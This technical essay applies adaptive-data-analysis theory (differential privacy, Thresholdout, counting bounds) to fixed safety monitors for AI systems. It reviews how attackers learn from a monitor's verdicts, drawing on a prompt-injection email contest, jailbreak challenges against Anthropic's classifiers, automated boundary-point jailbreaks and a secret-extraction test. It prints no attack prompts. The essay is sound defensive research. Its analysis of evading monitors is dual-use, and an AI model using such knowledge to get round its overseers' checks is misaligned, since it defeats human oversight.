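The proof that noise works uses differential privacy, a definition that computer scientists developed to protect people whose records are in a database. The idea is that the output should be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's record is replaced by another. Formally, a mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two samples S and S′ that differ in one point, and every set E of possible outputs:

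Pr( M(S) ∈ E ) ≤ e^ε · Pr( M(S′) ∈ E ) + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, replacing one point can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.1. A small positive δ allows a larger factor for rare outcomes.

This limits overfitting, in which the analyst's final query gives higher values to sample points than to unused points from the same population. Suppose we swap a sample point x for an unused point x′. The query chosen after the swap gives x, which is now unused, the population value on average. Privacy means that the swap hardly changes the probability that the analyst ends up with any particular query, so the query chosen with x in the sample must also give x nearly the population value on average. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a query that is true of 3% of the population is true of at most about 3.3% of the sample on average, compared with 100% in the example with three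 people.

Two properties extend this argument to a long series of queries. First, processing a private output cannot make it less private. The analyst sees the sample only through the mechanism's answers, so any query based on those answers is a processed version of private outputs, and the mechanism's designer doesn't need to know how the analyst chooses queries. Second, privacy declines slowly with repeated use. If each of k answers is private with a small parameter ε, all k answers together are private with a parameter of roughly ε√k, even when the queries are adaptive.

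Bassily and colleagues proved a tight version of the resulting guarantee. If a mechanism's answers are within α of the sample averages, and the whole conversation is differentially private with ε = α and a sufficiently small δ, then with high probability the answers are also within a constant multiple of α of the population values.

A short calculation, ignoring constants and logarithms, gives the n² limit for Gaussian noise. Changing one sample point changes an average by at most 1/n. Noise with standard deviation σ hides such a change with a privacy parameter of about 1/(nσ), which grows to √k/(nσ) over k queries. The guarantee requires both the noise and this total to be about α. Setting σ = α and √k/(nα) = α gives α = k^(1/4)/√n, so for a fixed α, k can grow in proportion to n². Woodruff and Zhou describe how the same method can also hide the random choices inside several copies of an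 algorithm.

### Why n² is close to the limit

Independent noise stops working at about n² queries because the analyst can ask the same query many times, or slight variations of it, and average the answers. If the mechanism sets its noise for k queries, averaging about √k repeats reduces the noise to about 1/√n, which is roughly the size of the accidental differences between sample and population. So k noisy answers reveal about as much as √k exact ones. Since exact answers fail after about n queries, noisy ones fail when √k is about n, which means k is about n².

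This leaves open whether a better mechanism could accurately answer more queries. Hardt and Ullman proved the first general limit, showing that no computationally efficient mechanism with n data points can stay accurate for about n³ adaptive queries. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered this to a constant times n², which matches the number that adding noise can handle, apart from logarithmic factors. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) describes the corresponding sample size for k queries, which grows roughly with √k, as essentially tight.

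Both proofs use fingerprinting codes, which were designed to catch film pirates. A company hides a different pattern of marks in each customer's copy, chosen so that even if several customers mix their copies, the result still identifies one of them. In the proofs, the possible data points replace the customers, and a query's values on those points replace the marks. The mechanism has to base its answers on the points in its sample, so a long enough series of accurate answers identifies one of those points. Hardt and Ullman's analyst needs about n² queries to find one point, then leaves that point out of later queries and starts again, so finding the whole sample takes about n³ queries. Steinke and Ullman's version finds the points as the queries proceed and needs only about n² in total. Once the analyst knows the sample, they can easily write a query on which it misrepresents the population.

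These results depend on several assumptions:

- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography relies on them. The analyst uses encryption to hide a query's values on points outside the sample, so that the mechanism can't use them.
- The number of possible data points grows faster than any polynomial in n. If the sample were much larger than the number of possible points, it would be a nearly perfect picture of the population, and exact averages would be safe.
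- The analyst knows the population, while the mechanism doesn't.

The first assumption is unnecessary if each data point has enough attributes (about n² in Steinke and Ullman's version), because then even a mechanism with unlimited computing power fails.

The limit holds even without the third assumption, which seems unfair because an analyst who already knew the population would have no reason to ask about it. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia that answering many more than n² queries is still hard when one party picks the population and another, who has no secret knowledge of it, asks the queries. The paper also cites a result that when a sample's points are correlated rather than independent, even a randomised mechanism can, under natural conditions, answer only about n adaptive queries.

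When the set of possible data points is not too large, a mechanism with enough computing power can answer exponentially many adaptive queries. But the known methods take time proportional to the number of possible points. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 10³⁰ possible points, so these methods are rarely practical. Lyu and Talwar (2024), in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*, showed that the sample size they require is nearly optimal, at least for mechanisms whose answers are accurate for both the sample and the population.

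For mechanisms that only have to be accurate for the population, the sample size known to be sufficient is still larger than the proven minimum. Answering k queries to within a margin of α takes about √k/α² data points with Gaussian noise, while the proven minimum is about √k/α. At a margin of 1 percentage point, these differ by a factor of 100. Both grow with √k, so that growth is well established, but the number of queries that a particular sample can support is much less certain.

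### A holdout set that can be reused

Adding noise to every answer is a nuisance for an honest analyst, most of whose findings may be sound. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues propose a method called Thresholdout that adds noise only when it is necessary. The analyst gets one part of the data, the training set, without restrictions. The mechanism keeps the other part, the holdout set, and uses it to check the analyst's findings. It works as follows:

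1. The mechanism starts with a threshold T, such as 0.04, and a budget B. It adds random noise to the threshold and keeps the result secret.
2. For each query, it computes the average on the training set and the average on the holdout set. It then compares the gap between them with the noisy threshold, adding fresh noise to the comparison.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, it returns the training average, and the budget stays the same.
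4. If the gap is above the threshold, it returns the holdout average plus noise. It also reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

For example, with a threshold of 4 points, if a classifier is right on 63% of the training set but only 50% of the holdout set, the gap of 13 points exceeds the threshold. The mechanism returns a number near 50%, and the analyst learns that the training result was mostly luck. If the classifier scores 63% on the training set and 62% on the holdout set, the mechanism returns the training score of 63%.

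In that second case, the analyst could have computed the answer from the training set alone. The only new information is that the two averages are close, as expected for any query that doesn't overfit. Because such answers reveal little about the holdout set, the mechanism can give a great many of them. Only surprising answers, which reveal more, reduce the budget.

A related method from the same paper, SparseValidate, makes it possible to count this information. It reports only whether each check failed, and it stops after B failures. A million unrestricted yes-or-no answers could form 2^1,000,000 different sequences. With B = 10, at most ten answers can be failures, which leaves only about 3·10⁵³ sequences, or about 180 bits of information instead of a million. The analyst learns about the holdout set only through the sequence of answers, so one can treat the analyst as having fixed a separate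 list of queries for each possible sequence in advance, and apply Hoeffding's inequality to all the lists together. For a margin of 5 percentage points and a 1% chance of error, about 28,500 holdout examples are enough for the million queries.

Thresholdout similarly guarantees that it can answer a number of queries exponential in the holdout set's size, n, as long as at most about n² of them overfit. This is a large improvement for an analyst who overfits occasionally and by accident. It doesn't help against one who overfits deliberately, because every query can then use up budget, and the limit is again about n².

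The researchers tested the method on artificial data with 10,000 training points, 10,000 holdout points, 10,000 variables and random labels. The simulated analyst picked the variables most strongly correlated with the label in the training set, then kept those whose correlation had the same sign in the holdout set and was large enough in both. With 500 variables, a classifier built this way appeared to be more than 63% accurate on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. The holdout set failed to reveal the error because the analyst had also used it to choose the variables. When the analyst could access the holdout set only through Thresholdout, it gave a valid estimate.

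### Whether the mechanism needs randomness

Every method above that reaches n² adds random noise. Cohen and colleagues proved that a deterministic mechanism, which always gives the same answer in the same situation, can't do as well if the analyst has unlimited computing power. For every deterministic mechanism, there is a population and an analyst who can force an error of more than 10 percentage points within a constant times n·log n queries, with a probability of at least 90%. The first version of their paper, from July 2026, covered only special cases. They obtained the general proof with ChatGPT (Astra 6).

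The attack works by eliminating candidate samples. Suppose the population consists of 20n equally likely points, and the analyst knows all of them but not which n are in the sample. At first, every possible sample is a candidate. Because the mechanism is deterministic, the analyst can compute in advance the answer it would give to any query for each candidate. A query is useful if these answers differ, because the actual answer then rules out some candidates.

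To find such a query, the analyst orders the points and considers a series of queries, each including one more point than the last. The true answer is 0 for the query that includes no points and 1 for the query that includes all of them. An accurate mechanism's answers must therefore rise from near 0 to near 1 somewhere along the series.

Suppose for now that the mechanism uses only a query's values on its own sample. Adding one point to the query can then change the answer only for candidates that contain that point, so no single step can switch nearly all the candidates from a low answer to a high one. Somewhere around the middle of the series there must be a query for which no single answer fits more than 90% of the candidates. When the analyst asks this query, any answer rules out at least a tenth of them. The argument could fail if most of the remaining candidates shared a point, but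 there are never more than 1.25n such points, so the analyst can include them in every query from the start.

There are (20n)ⁿ candidates at the beginning, and each query leaves at most nine tenths of them. The number of queries needed to get down to one is therefore at most about:

log((20n)ⁿ) / log(10/9) ≈ 9.5 · n · ln(20n)

For a sample of 1,000 points, this is about 94,000 queries, compared with n² = 1,000,000. When only one candidate is left, the analyst knows the sample. The analyst can then ask one query that includes only the sample points and another that includes every point. Both have the value 1 on the whole sample, so the mechanism can't distinguish them. But the true answer is at most 5% for the first and 100% for the second, so at least one of the mechanism's answers must be badly wrong.

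A real mechanism can examine the whole query, not only the query's values on the sample. The general proof handles this by placing the population's points at random in an enormous set of possible points and giving all the other points random values. The mechanism then can't distinguish the values outside its sample that matter from the random ones, so it answers the attack's queries almost as if it had only the values on its sample.

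The same argument shows how much randomness a mechanism needs. If the mechanism uses b secret random bits, the analyst treats them as another unknown and has 2^b times as many candidates to eliminate. Each random bit adds at most about 6.6 queries to the attack, so the total is at most proportional to n·log n + b. To withstand about n² queries from an unlimited analyst, a mechanism therefore needs roughly n² random bits, and existing methods show that this is enough.

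An analyst with unlimited computing power is unrealistic, though, because with 1,000 sample points the analyst would have to simulate the mechanism on about 10^4,301 candidate samples. Cohen and colleagues show that a deterministic mechanism can again answer roughly n² queries from analysts with feasible computing power, assuming that pseudorandom generators exist. These are programs that stretch a short random string into a long one that no feasible computation can distinguish from a truly random one.

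The mechanism gets the short random string from the sample itself. It divides half of the sample into about √n blocks, splits each block in two, and records a 1 or a 0 depending on which part comes first in dictionary order. Because the points were drawn independently, each block acts as a fair coin flip. The mechanism stretches these bits with the generator and adds the result as noise when it uses the other half of the sample to answer queries. This might not work if nearly all the points are identical, but then the mechanism can answer each query with that query's value at the most common point. In either case, the data are the mechanism's only source of randomness, and the protection lasts only as long as the analyst can't predict the noise.

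## Applying the theory to a fixed monitor

A trained monitor is partly a product of chance. The developer collected one of many possible sets of training examples, and random numbers determined the model's starting values and the order of the examples. Different random numbers would have produced a slightly different monitor. We can therefore apply the theory of adaptive data analysis to monitors. The population is all the monitors the developer might have trained, and the deployed monitor is a sample of size one. Each input is a query, and its answer for any given monitor is whether that monitor flags the input.

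| Adaptive data analysis | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|
| Population | All the monitors the developer might have trained |
| Sample of n points | The deployed monitor, so n = 1 |
| Query | An input |
| Population value of the query | Share of possible monitors that flag the input |
| Answer from the sample | Whether the deployed monitor flags the input |
| Overfitting | An input passes this monitor, although most others would flag it |

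The theorems in the previous section are about data, so this correspondence extends them to a case their proofs do not discuss. With n = 1, the limits of about n and n² queries both come to about one query, so they offer no real protection. A different argument, which counts the possible sequences of answers, works for a sample of any size.

Monitors trained in the same way do differ in their verdicts. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained a classifier of toxic comments 40 times, changing only the random numbers, and kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a public reference model. On a large collection of statements, 34% received conflicting verdicts, meaning at least one version flagged the statement and at least one did not. The share was 38% for statements about race and 20% for misogynistic or misandrist ones.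 The versions conflicted even on some statements on which all human annotators agreed. These were small models, and several of the test collections were deliberately difficult, so current monitors may agree more often. However, all the versions were trained on the same examples, and varying those too would probably increase the disagreement.

### Overfitting and shared misses

In a grid where each row is a possible monitor and each column is a harmful input, a mark shows that the monitor lets the input pass. If submitters send all the inputs equally often, a monitor's miss rate is the share of its row that is marked. An input x's pass share, s(x), is the share of its column that is marked, which is the probability that a newly trained monitor would let x pass.

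If an input passes the deployed monitor but has a low pass share, the submitter has overfitted to the monitor. An input with a high pass share is a shared miss, and it would probably have passed whichever monitor the developer had deployed. Let X be the harmful input that a submitter settles on after seeing some answers. Its chance of passing has two parts:

Pr(deployed monitor passes X) = average of s(X) + overfitting gap

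Suppose the inputs that submitters settle on pass the deployed monitor 60% of the time and newly trained monitors 45% of the time. Overfitting then accounts for 15 points, and the other 45 would remain if the developer retrained the monitor. A developer can measure this split by running successful inputs through a few retrained monitors.

The theory limits only the overfitting gap. If the training examples include none in a particular language, every monitor trained on such examples may miss harmful requests in that language. A submitter can then get past the deployed monitor without learning anything about it, for instance by practising on a different one.

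Evidence from image recognition suggests that classifiers can share most of their errors. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers with an average accuracy of 75.6%. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. These figures imply that when one classifier was wrong about an image, another was also wrong roughly 70% of the time. The classifiers varied in design, so monitors that differ only in their random numbers might share even more of their errors.

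Whether a miss counts as shared depends on which monitors the population includes. The gap in language coverage is a shared miss among monitors trained on the same examples, but it might be rare in a wider population that includes monitors trained on other data. The population also has to reflect what the submitter doesn't know. A submitter with a copy of the deployed monitor can test inputs on it privately, and for them the population contains only that monitor.

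### The counting bound

Suppose that no harmful input passes more than a share p of the possible monitors. A submitter who knows nothing about the deployed monitor then has a chance of at most p with any one input. The following argument limits how much t yes-or-no answers can raise that chance:

1. Treat the submitter's strategy as a rule that picks the next input from the answers so far. If the strategy involves random choices, fix those in advance as well.
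2. There are at most 2^t possible sequences of t answers, or histories. The rule leads from each history to one final input, so one could write down all 2^t final inputs before the developer trains the monitor.
3. Each harmful input on this list passes the deployed monitor with a probability of at most p.
4. The submitter can succeed only if the monitor passes at least one input on the list. The probability of that is at most the sum of the individual probabilities.

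This gives the bound:

Pr(the final input passes) ≤ 2^t · p

The argument comes from Dwork and colleagues, who used it for datasets. Their theorem covers an analysis with a limited number of possible outputs, each of which would be misleading for at most a share β of datasets. The chance of a misleading result is then at most β times the number of outputs. The theorem makes no assumption about the dataset's distribution, so one can replace the dataset with a randomly trained monitor, which is the only step missing from their paper.

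With p at one in a million, the bound is about 0.1% after 10 answers and 3% after 15. After 20 answers, there are 2^20 (1,048,576) possible histories, so the bound exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything. Making p a thousand times smaller allows only about ten more answers before this happens. More detailed answers raise the bound faster, because each answer multiplies the number of possible histories by the number of values it can take. If the service returns a score from 1 to 100, the bound reaches 100% after three answers.

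The bound is an upper limit on the submitter's chance of success, not a forecast of it. In principle, a submitter could succeed as fast as the bound allows. Suppose there are 2^20 possible monitors, each with its own code of 20 binary digits, and each harmful input gets past only the monitor with one particular code. There are also 20 harmless questions, one for each digit, and a monitor flags a question exactly when the matching digit is 1. A submitter could ask all 20 questions, work out the code, and send the one harmful input that gets past that monitor. But there is no reason to expect a real monitor's responses to be organized this neatly.

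Answers that the submitter could have predicted also help much less than the bound allows. Suppose the submitter asks 20 harmless questions, and 1% of possible monitors flag each one, independently of the others. In 99.9% of cases, the deployed monitor flags at most two of them, which leaves only 211 likely histories. The submitter's chance of success is then at most 211 in a million plus 0.1% for the other histories, or about 0.12%.

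Smith describes a version of the bound that depends on how much information the answers reveal. If they reveal k bits, an event with a small probability γ can become at most about 2^k times as likely. However, a small average k isn't enough. In the example with the codes, a service might reveal nothing to 19 users out of 20 and the whole code to the twentieth. The average would be one bit per user, but 5% of users could get a harmful input through.

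The largest practical problem is that a developer can't measure p. If all 35 versions of a monitor flag an input, the input could still pass about 8% of possible monitors, at the 95% confidence level. With p at 8%, the bound guarantees nothing after four answers. Showing that a single input passes at most one monitor in a million would take about three million retrained monitors, and the bound requires this for every harmful input. The bound is therefore useful for understanding how answers erode protection, but not for certifying a particular monitor.

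### A published bound for classifiers

The closest published precedent is by Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*. They also treat a classifier as a random draw from those that a training method could produce. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the training method, but not the training examples or the random numbers. The attacker asks the classifier to label some points, then chooses small changes to inputs that should cause errors. The attack succeeds if it causes at least half as many errors as the best attack by someone with full knowledge of the classifier. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, the attacker needs at least this many queries:

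log₂( (1 − κ) / largest share of possible classifiers on which any one fixed attack succeeds )

Solving this for the probability of success again gives 2^t · p, where p is the share in the formula. The paper is about points in space rather than language, so it supports the form of the argument more than any particular number for language-model filters.

Głuch and Urbanke also show that the number of queries an attacker needs can vary widely. In one of their examples, the two classes lie along two parallel lines, and the classifier separates them with a straight boundary. An attacker can find a point on the boundary by binary search. Each answer halves the remaining interval, so 20 answers locate the point to within about a millionth of the original interval. Two such points determine the whole boundary, however many examples the developer used for training. A nearest-neighbour classifier,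 which gives each input the label of the closest training example, is much harder to map because each example affects the boundary only nearby. The attacker therefore needs a number of queries at least proportional to the number of training examples.

It is unclear where a language-model monitor falls between these two. For some training methods, Głuch and Urbanke prove that a classifier with a lower error rate also withstands more queries, but halving the error rate raises the guaranteed number by only about one.

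### When every attempt is harmful

The exponential growth disappears if the submitter sends only harmful inputs, sees only whether each one passed, and needs a single success. The first pass then ends the search, so whenever the submitter has to choose another input, all the earlier answers were "blocked". Only one history is possible at each step, which means that the submitter could have written down the whole list of inputs before starting. The chance of success is at most the sum of the chances for the inputs on that list:

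Pr(at least one of t attempts passes) ≤ t · p

This follows from how Dwork and colleagues count histories for SparseValidate, again with a monitor in place of the dataset. The table compares the two bounds when p is one in a million.

| t | Answers can vary without ending the search: 2^t · p | Every attempt is harmful and the first pass ends the search: t · p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
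| 15 | 3.3% | 0.0015% |
| 20 | no guarantee | 0.002% |
| 1,000 | no guarantee | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | no guarantee | 10% |

The bound t · p is close to the success rate for independent retries as long as that rate is low. A well-planned list of inputs can do somewhat better than independent retries. If each input passes a different one of a million equally likely monitors, trying all million inputs is certain to succeed, while a million independent retries would succeed 63% of the time.

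A submitter can learn faster than this only if the answers can vary without ending the search. Harmless questions near the monitor's threshold can provide such answers, because some possible monitors flag them and others don't. The conflicting verdicts that Gomez and colleagues found suggest that borderline inputs are common. Scores and explanations also vary from one blocked attempt to the next. If the submitter wants many successes, the first one also provides useful information. In the earlier example of a filter with a weakness to one unusual style, the first success took about 1,000 attempts and each later one took about two. Rules that remove a user after several flags fall between the two bounds, because they limit how many flags a history can contain.

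The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes a similar distinction for detectors of AI models with harmful goals. A developer can use such a detector to check a finished model and, if the detector flags it, train a new model from scratch. The process ends when a model passes, so t · p applies, where p is the largest share of possible detectors that any one harmful model would pass. If the developer instead trains a model against the detector, thousands of verdicts shape the model and t · p no longer applies.

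The post also considers the objection that a detector may be too weak. If only 1% of models have the intended goals, and those models are only twice as likely to pass as the others, about 98% of the models that pass still have the wrong goals. This can happen without any overfitting.

### Whether a fixed monitor must degrade

It is tempting to conclude that any fixed monitor must degrade quickly once a submitter can learn from its answers. That conclusion depends on four premises:

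- The monitor misses some harmful inputs that the submitter is able to produce.
- The submitter can make enough attempts before losing access or facing a new monitor.
- The answers distinguish between possible monitors without ending the search.
- The submitter can use those answers to find a harmful input that passes.

Most monitors that judge language miss some harmful inputs, but some narrower checks may not. If a rule blocks every payment above $1,000 and reads the amount correctly, no rewording will get a payment of $5,000 through. Głuch and Urbanke give a mathematical example in which a classifier with enough training data places its boundary halfway between the two classes. Because the attacker can change each input only slightly, no input can cross the boundary, and extra queries don't help. Such checks are usually limited by their narrow domain. The payment rule, for example, doesn't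 stop six payments of $900.

If every attempt has at least some fixed chance of finding an input the monitor misses, a submitter with unlimited attempts will eventually succeed, even without learning from earlier ones. In practice, the number of attempts depends on their cost, the service's limits, and whether the service can recognise someone who returns with a new account.

How much a submitter can learn from the answers depends largely on whether the service returns scores or only verdicts. A submitter who sees only verdicts has to find borderline inputs first, and these may reveal little about which dangerous requests the monitor misses. For example, verdicts on chemistry homework questions might be unrelated to the unusual phrasing that would get a dangerous request past the monitor.

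The most doubtful premise is that the submitter can make good use of the answers. The theory's bound holds even against an analyst with unlimited computing power who knows the whole population. Making full use of 20 answers could require working out how an enormous number of possible monitors would have responded to each input. Real submitters have only a rough idea of what those monitors are like, so they may need far more answers than the bound suggests.

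Even if all four premises hold, the counting bound doesn't show that the monitor will fail quickly. Once the guarantee runs out, the bound only stops ruling out failure. Other proofs show that about n² queries will defeat any efficient mechanism that must answer every query accurately, but they don't apply here because a monitor doesn't have to give accurate answers about the population of monitors.

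### Evidence from reused test sets

Machine-learning researchers have used the same test sets for years, which in effect tests how much ordinary analysts overfit. The test set is the sample, each new model is a query, and the model's score is the answer. Dwork and colleagues cite the competition built on ImageNet, a large image collection, as a case where entrants typically reuse a holdout set many times. But studies from 2019 found surprisingly little overfitting there or on Kaggle.

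Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two popular image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set. The pattern across models suggests a cause other than overfitting to the old sets. Later models had more opportunity to overfit, so if overfitting were the cause, their gains should have been smaller on the new sets. Instead, each additional point of accuracy on the old set came with about 1.7 additional points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set.

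The researchers concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. Changing only how strongly human annotators had to agree on an image's label moved average accuracy on ImageNet by about 14 points. But the researchers could not rule out that reuse had inflated every model's old score by a similar amount.

Kaggle allows a cleaner comparison, because the public test set and the private one used for the final ranking are usually random parts of the same data. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions, one of which had more than 35,000 submissions. Among the best submissions, any overfitting typically inflated public accuracy by less than one percentage point. The competitions with large gaps mostly had flawed splits or very small test sets, including one with 90 public examples. The researchers suggest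 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

More recent results are similar. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that public and private scores generally move in parallel, though with considerable variance. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reviews studies of programs that automatically search for a model's best settings. In one, scores were often lower on test data than on validation data, especially with about 1,000 examples or fewer, but longer searches did not widen the gap.

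Reuse may have done so little damage for at least two reasons. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers mainly look at whether a model beats the previous best, which greatly reduces the number of possible histories of feedback. If 1,000 models set ten records, identifying the record-setters takes about 78 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for unrestricted yes-or-no answers. Mania and colleagues point instead to the similarity of the models, since a thousand nearly identical queries risk less overfitting than a thousand different ones. For a test set of 50,000 images, a standard calculation guarantees accuracy estimates to within one percentage point for about 257,000 models chosen in advance. Accounting for the models' similarity raises this number about fourfold.

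These results weaken the claim that adaptive reuse always causes rapid overfitting, but they offer only limited reassurance about monitors. A submitter can use every answer and vary inputs far more than researchers vary their models. The test sets that showed little overfitting also had thousands of examples, whereas the deployed monitor is a sample of one.

The incentives also differ. A competitor who overfits to the public scores risks losing places in the final ranking. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Higgs boson competition on Kaggle in which one team deliberately tuned its entry to the public scores, led the public ranking, and finished eighth out of nearly 2,000 participants. Someone trying to get past a monitor doesn't face that risk, because their input only has to pass the deployed monitor, even if other monitors would catch it.

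## What tests with adaptive attackers have measured

The clearest way to measure how much attackers learn from a filter's answers would be to give two groups the same number of attempts and show the answers to only one group. Almost no one has done this. Most tests count how many attempts an attacker with feedback needed, which combines the effects of learning and repetition. Other details in the results sometimes distinguish the two effects.

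### An email contest that counted submissions

The most detailed public counts come from a prompt-injection contest run largely by Microsoft researchers and described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). Participants attacked a simulated email assistant by submitting emails with instructions meant for it. An email succeeded if the assistant read it, the defence didn't flag it, and the assistant then sent a particular message. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions in two phases.

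The organisers told participants in general terms how each defence worked. After every submission, participants learned which steps had succeeded, including whether the defence had flagged the email, but they couldn't see what the assistant wrote. Failed attempts carried no penalty.

Three of the defences monitored for attacks. One was a text classifier trained to recognise prompt injections. Another was an activation-based detector, which compared a language model's internal numbers before and after it read the email for signs that the model's task had changed. The third was a language model prompted to act as a judge.

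| First phase | Text classifier | Activation-based detector | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean submissions before a team's first success | 89 | 159 | 506 |
| Standard deviation | 426 | 519 | 948 |
| Share of teams that ever succeeded, data-theft task on GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 44% | 32% |
| Share of working attacks flagged in a later replay | 60% | 76% | 99.4% |
| False flags on 1,000 real office emails | 0% | 4.0% | 5.0% |

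The standard deviations are very large. For the text classifier, the standard deviation was nearly five times the mean. It would have been about equal to the mean if every team had the same constant chance of success with each submission. For example, 97 teams that needed 14 submissions each and three that needed about 2,500 would produce the same mean and standard deviation. The typical team therefore probably needed far fewer than 89 submissions. Teams also reused attacks that had worked elsewhere in the contest, which would have made some first successes very quick.

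The means include only the teams that eventually succeeded. In the data-theft task, where the assistant had to send out a figure from another email, 68% of the teams that faced the judge never succeeded, compared with 40% for the text classifier. Leaving these teams out makes all the defences look easier to beat than they were, and the effect is largest for the judge.

However, the judge flagged more harmless email. A text classifier with a threshold low enough to flag 5% of office email would presumably have caught more attacks too. The counts also depend on the task, since an email could get past the monitor and still fail to influence the assistant. Across the four tasks, the judge's mean ranged from 225 to 677 submissions. Evading a monitor seems to have made attacks weaker. About 19% of the flagged emails got the assistant to try to send a message, compared with 4% of the unflagged ones.

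The replay gives some indication of how much teams learned. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the roughly 25,000 first-phase emails that had triggered the sending tool through every monitor. The text classifier missed 39.6% and the judge missed 0.6%. If teams had drawn their attacks from this pool without regard to the monitor they faced, beating the judge should have taken about 66 times as many submissions as beating the classifier. Among successful teams, it took about six times as many. Excluding unsuccessful teams explains some of this gap, but the rest is probably because teams facing the judge searched for the kinds of email it missed.

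The second phase had stronger defences and a blocklist that stopped close variants of earlier attacks. On the new attacks, the original text classifier's detection rate fell from 60% to 43%, and an updated version's fell from 68% to 49%. Participants in this phase faced only the updated version, so many of the weaknesses they found were common to both versions. The judge's miss rate rose from 0.6% to 3.5%. But the activation-based detector caught 90% of the new attacks, compared with 76% of the old ones. No submission got past all the defences combined when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers had changed so many things at once that it is impossible to tell from the contest which change was responsible.

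### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

The best evidence that a fixed classifier can withstand skilled attackers comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic trained them on examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In the first large test, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) challenged outside testers to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the harmful questions in a field. The testers had ten target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. About 183 active testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, or at least 3,000 by a cautious estimate.

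The testers didn't find a universal jailbreak, but they got some harmful information. An answer passed if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unprotected model's answer. Nine of the 113 reports passed on more than six questions, but none passed on all ten. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report passed on more than five questions, and no tester passed on more than six across all their reports. Many of the best reports seem to have exploited the automatic grading, for instance with very long answers that scored well because of their length.

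One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak because a programming error in the system around the classifier let the model continue for up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had correctly flagged the answer.

This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so nobody could have deployed it. The test shows that a fixed classifier can resist thousands of hours of attack if its developer accepts a very high rate of false flags.

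Anthropic then tested a system with far fewer false flags in a seven-day public demonstration in February 2025, and deliberately left the classifiers unchanged. Anthropic reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours making more than 300,000 chat attempts. Nobody got past all eight of the challenge's questions about chemical weapons in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that Anthropic considered borderline.

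If successes were equally likely on every day, the chance of all four falling in the last two days would be less than 1%. This is consistent with participants learning how to get past the classifiers. But they had to pass the questions one after another, so success would have come late even if their chance of passing each question had stayed the same. Anthropic also announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have attracted more effort. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which someone seeking real weapons information would find much harder to judge.

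Anthropic's successor system, published in January 2026, refused only 0.05% of production traffic during a month-long trial. Cunningham and colleagues compared it with three earlier designs on eight target questions. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer on more than five of the questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
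|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.07% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.04% |
| Two stages, cheap then expensive | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.04% |
| Successor, with a probe as the first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the successor. They found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find and didn't extend to all eight questions. Four of the vulnerabilities in the oldest design worked on every question, as did one in the design with a single classifier for the whole exchange.

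The successor's lower rate is encouraging but rests on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. Even at the oldest design's rate, testers would have found one or none in that many attempts about 12% of the time. The absence of a universal jailbreak is also less reassuring given the history of the two-stage system. Testers in the reward programme found no method that got fully detailed answers to all its target questions, but outside experts later found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote by Cunningham and colleagues.

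A rate per 100,000 attempts is also a poor guide to what happens after the first success, because it counts a vulnerability once no matter how often someone can reuse it. The tester who spent 30 hours on the successor found a method that worked on at least six of the eight questions. Only the first success took much effort, as with the earlier filter that was weak against one unusual style, whereas independent successes would each have required a separate search.

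In February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues) that an automated search had succeeded against deployed classifiers. Its only feedback was whether each attempt was flagged. The search did draw many flags.

### Nine defences against a persistent program

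An April 2026 test also used an automated attacker, but against simpler defences. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, such as an access token, into a language model's standing instructions. A second model tried to extract them, making ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds and using the replies to revise its attempts. Most of the researchers work at Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's product.

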